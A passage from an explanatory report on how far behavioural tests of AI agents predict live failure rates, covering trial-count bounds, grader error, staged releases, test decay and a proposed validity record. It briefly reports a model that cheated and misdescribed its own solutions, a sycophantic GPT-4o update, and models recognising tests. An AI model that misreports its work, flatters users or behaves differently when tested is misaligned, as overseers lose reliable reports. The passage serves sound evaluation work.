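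Graders also do better when they can read the model's private reasoning, which outside assessors usually can't. When graders couldn't read it, the error in Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts of concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, although the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

Human labels also contain errors. When a grader flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, peralice skimmed the records and at first concluded that the grader was faulty. A closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions, so the grader was right.

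### What 3,000 clean trials can show

Suppose the retailer's agent passes all n trials in a test. If the trials are independent and its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence. When p is small, this rate is very close to 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures a day at a million conversations |
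|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

An agent that passes all 3,000 trials could therefore still fail 1,000 times a day at a service that handles a million conversations a day. The agent may be much safer, but 3,000 trials are too few to show it.

Even this bound holds only if the trials resemble live use. If all 3,000 are in English, but one customer in 20 writes in another language and the agent mishandles every one of those conversations, the live failure rate is 5 per cent, or 50 times the supposed maximum. Repeating a prompt reveals little about other requests, but it has some use with agents because, as Mirto and colleagues point out, chance and the availability of tools can lead an agent to act differently from the same start. An imperfect grader also weakens the bound. If it catches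 only half of all failures, 3,000 clean trials rule out only failure rates above 1 in 500, which is double the original bound.

When Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, they used stricter conditions and assumed that their search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. They found nothing new, which on that assumption ruled out any single new kind more common than about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations, or 29 cases a day at a million conversations a day. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

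For such rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. If 1 per cent of a million daily conversations involve refunds above €100, a tester could run all 3,000 trials on such conversations. If none failed, there could still be up to ten failures a day among them, instead of 1,000. The trials would not cover improper refunds that began with some other request. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly lists simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing.

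### Release to a small share of users

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small group first and extends it if nothing goes wrong. This checks the test results against real use while limiting the harm. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) proposes a sequence for software that decides which AI model should handle each request:

1. Replay past requests and compare the new version's choices with the old one's.
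2. Run the new version in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions on requests but nobody carries them out.
3. Let it handle low-risk tasks, with the old version and a person as backups.
4. Assign users or groups to the two versions at random, where possible, and compare the results.

It also asks the company to set its pass marks beforehand and to report results for each kind of work separately, because a good average can hide a bad result on one kind.

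The later stages can reveal things that replay cannot. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that old records don't contain the requests users held back because the previous system was too slow. A faster or more capable agent may attract those requests, and they may be riskier than the old ones.

A small release is a weak check on rare faults, however. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 10,000 and a new version doubles this rate. At a service with a million conversations a day, a release to 1 per cent of users covers 70,000 conversations in a week, so the company would expect 14 faults instead of seven. If it raised an alarm at 13 or more, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm and would miss the doubling about one time in three. With 10 per cent of users, it would expect 140 faults instead of 70, and the difference would be obvious.

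The company must also measure the right thing. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update looked good because the users liked it.

Releasing a model to staff first is another form of staged release. OpenAI paused the internal release of a model designed for long tasks after several incidents, then built new tests based on them. It found that progress on these tests led to safer behaviour in live use. This is some evidence that tests based on real failures predict live behaviour, although OpenAI gives no rates for comparison. There seems to be no published count of the faults that staged releases catch after earlier tests miss them.

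### How a test expires while the system stays the same

A test can lose its validity even if nobody changes the agent, for example because people start using it differently. Williams and colleagues found that the live rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than it changed between that model and the next. OpenAI also edited the models' instructions during those periods, so users may not explain all of the variation. Williams and colleagues nevertheless conclude that forecasts should probably use the most recent conversations available.

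A test also becomes outdated when new attacks appear or its answers leak. Answers to BrowseComp have appeared in academic papers, blog posts and public code discussions, where a model that searches the web may find them. The same model could therefore score higher a year later without getting any better at searching.

The grader may change too. OpenAI had to recalculate GPT-5's scores on the hard prompts before comparing them with those of later models, because its graders had changed since the original report. The retailer could detect such a change by keeping 500 human-labelled conversations and running the grader on them before every test. If the agent's score rises but the grader has also become more lenient on those 500, the agent may not have improved.

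### A validity record for a behavioural test

An assessor who relies on a test score needs to know how the tester obtained it and how well earlier scores matched the system's behaviour in live use. The entries below are a proposal based on the problems above.

| Entry | What current practice supplies |
|---|---|
| The behaviour, with a written definition and a unit, such as cases per reply | Williams and colleagues define all 20 kinds and count them per reply |
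| The source and dates of the test inputs, and what they leave out | Supplied in the same study |
| A forecast of the live rate, fixed before anyone sees the outcome, and the rate observed later | Supplied for GPT-5.4 |
| The number of trials and the highest failure rate they fail to rule out | Supplied for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 |
| The grader's version, and its agreement with people on flagged and unflagged replies | The grading model is named, but both agreement figures are missing |
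| How often the model recognises the test, and how much this changes the score | OpenAI and Anthropic measure recognition; Hsu and Arnesen have begun to measure the effect |
| The results of a staged release, set beside the forecast | *MetaRoute-Bench* proposes such a comparison but reports no results |
| The events that end the test's validity, and who must then renew it | Williams and colleagues set none |

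Most of the supplied entries come from one company's studies of its own chatbot. The retailer could produce a smaller record when it next changes models. It would replay 5,000 recent conversations using simulated tools, write down the expected rate of each fault, and have two people label 300 unflagged replies and 200 flagged ones, or all the flagged ones if there were fewer than 200. Two weeks after the release, it would grade a new sample of live conversations in the same way. With 5,000 conversations, it could only check forecasts for fairly common faults, such as wrong answers about returns. For improper refunds, it would still depend on the €100 limit and on trials aimed at that limit.
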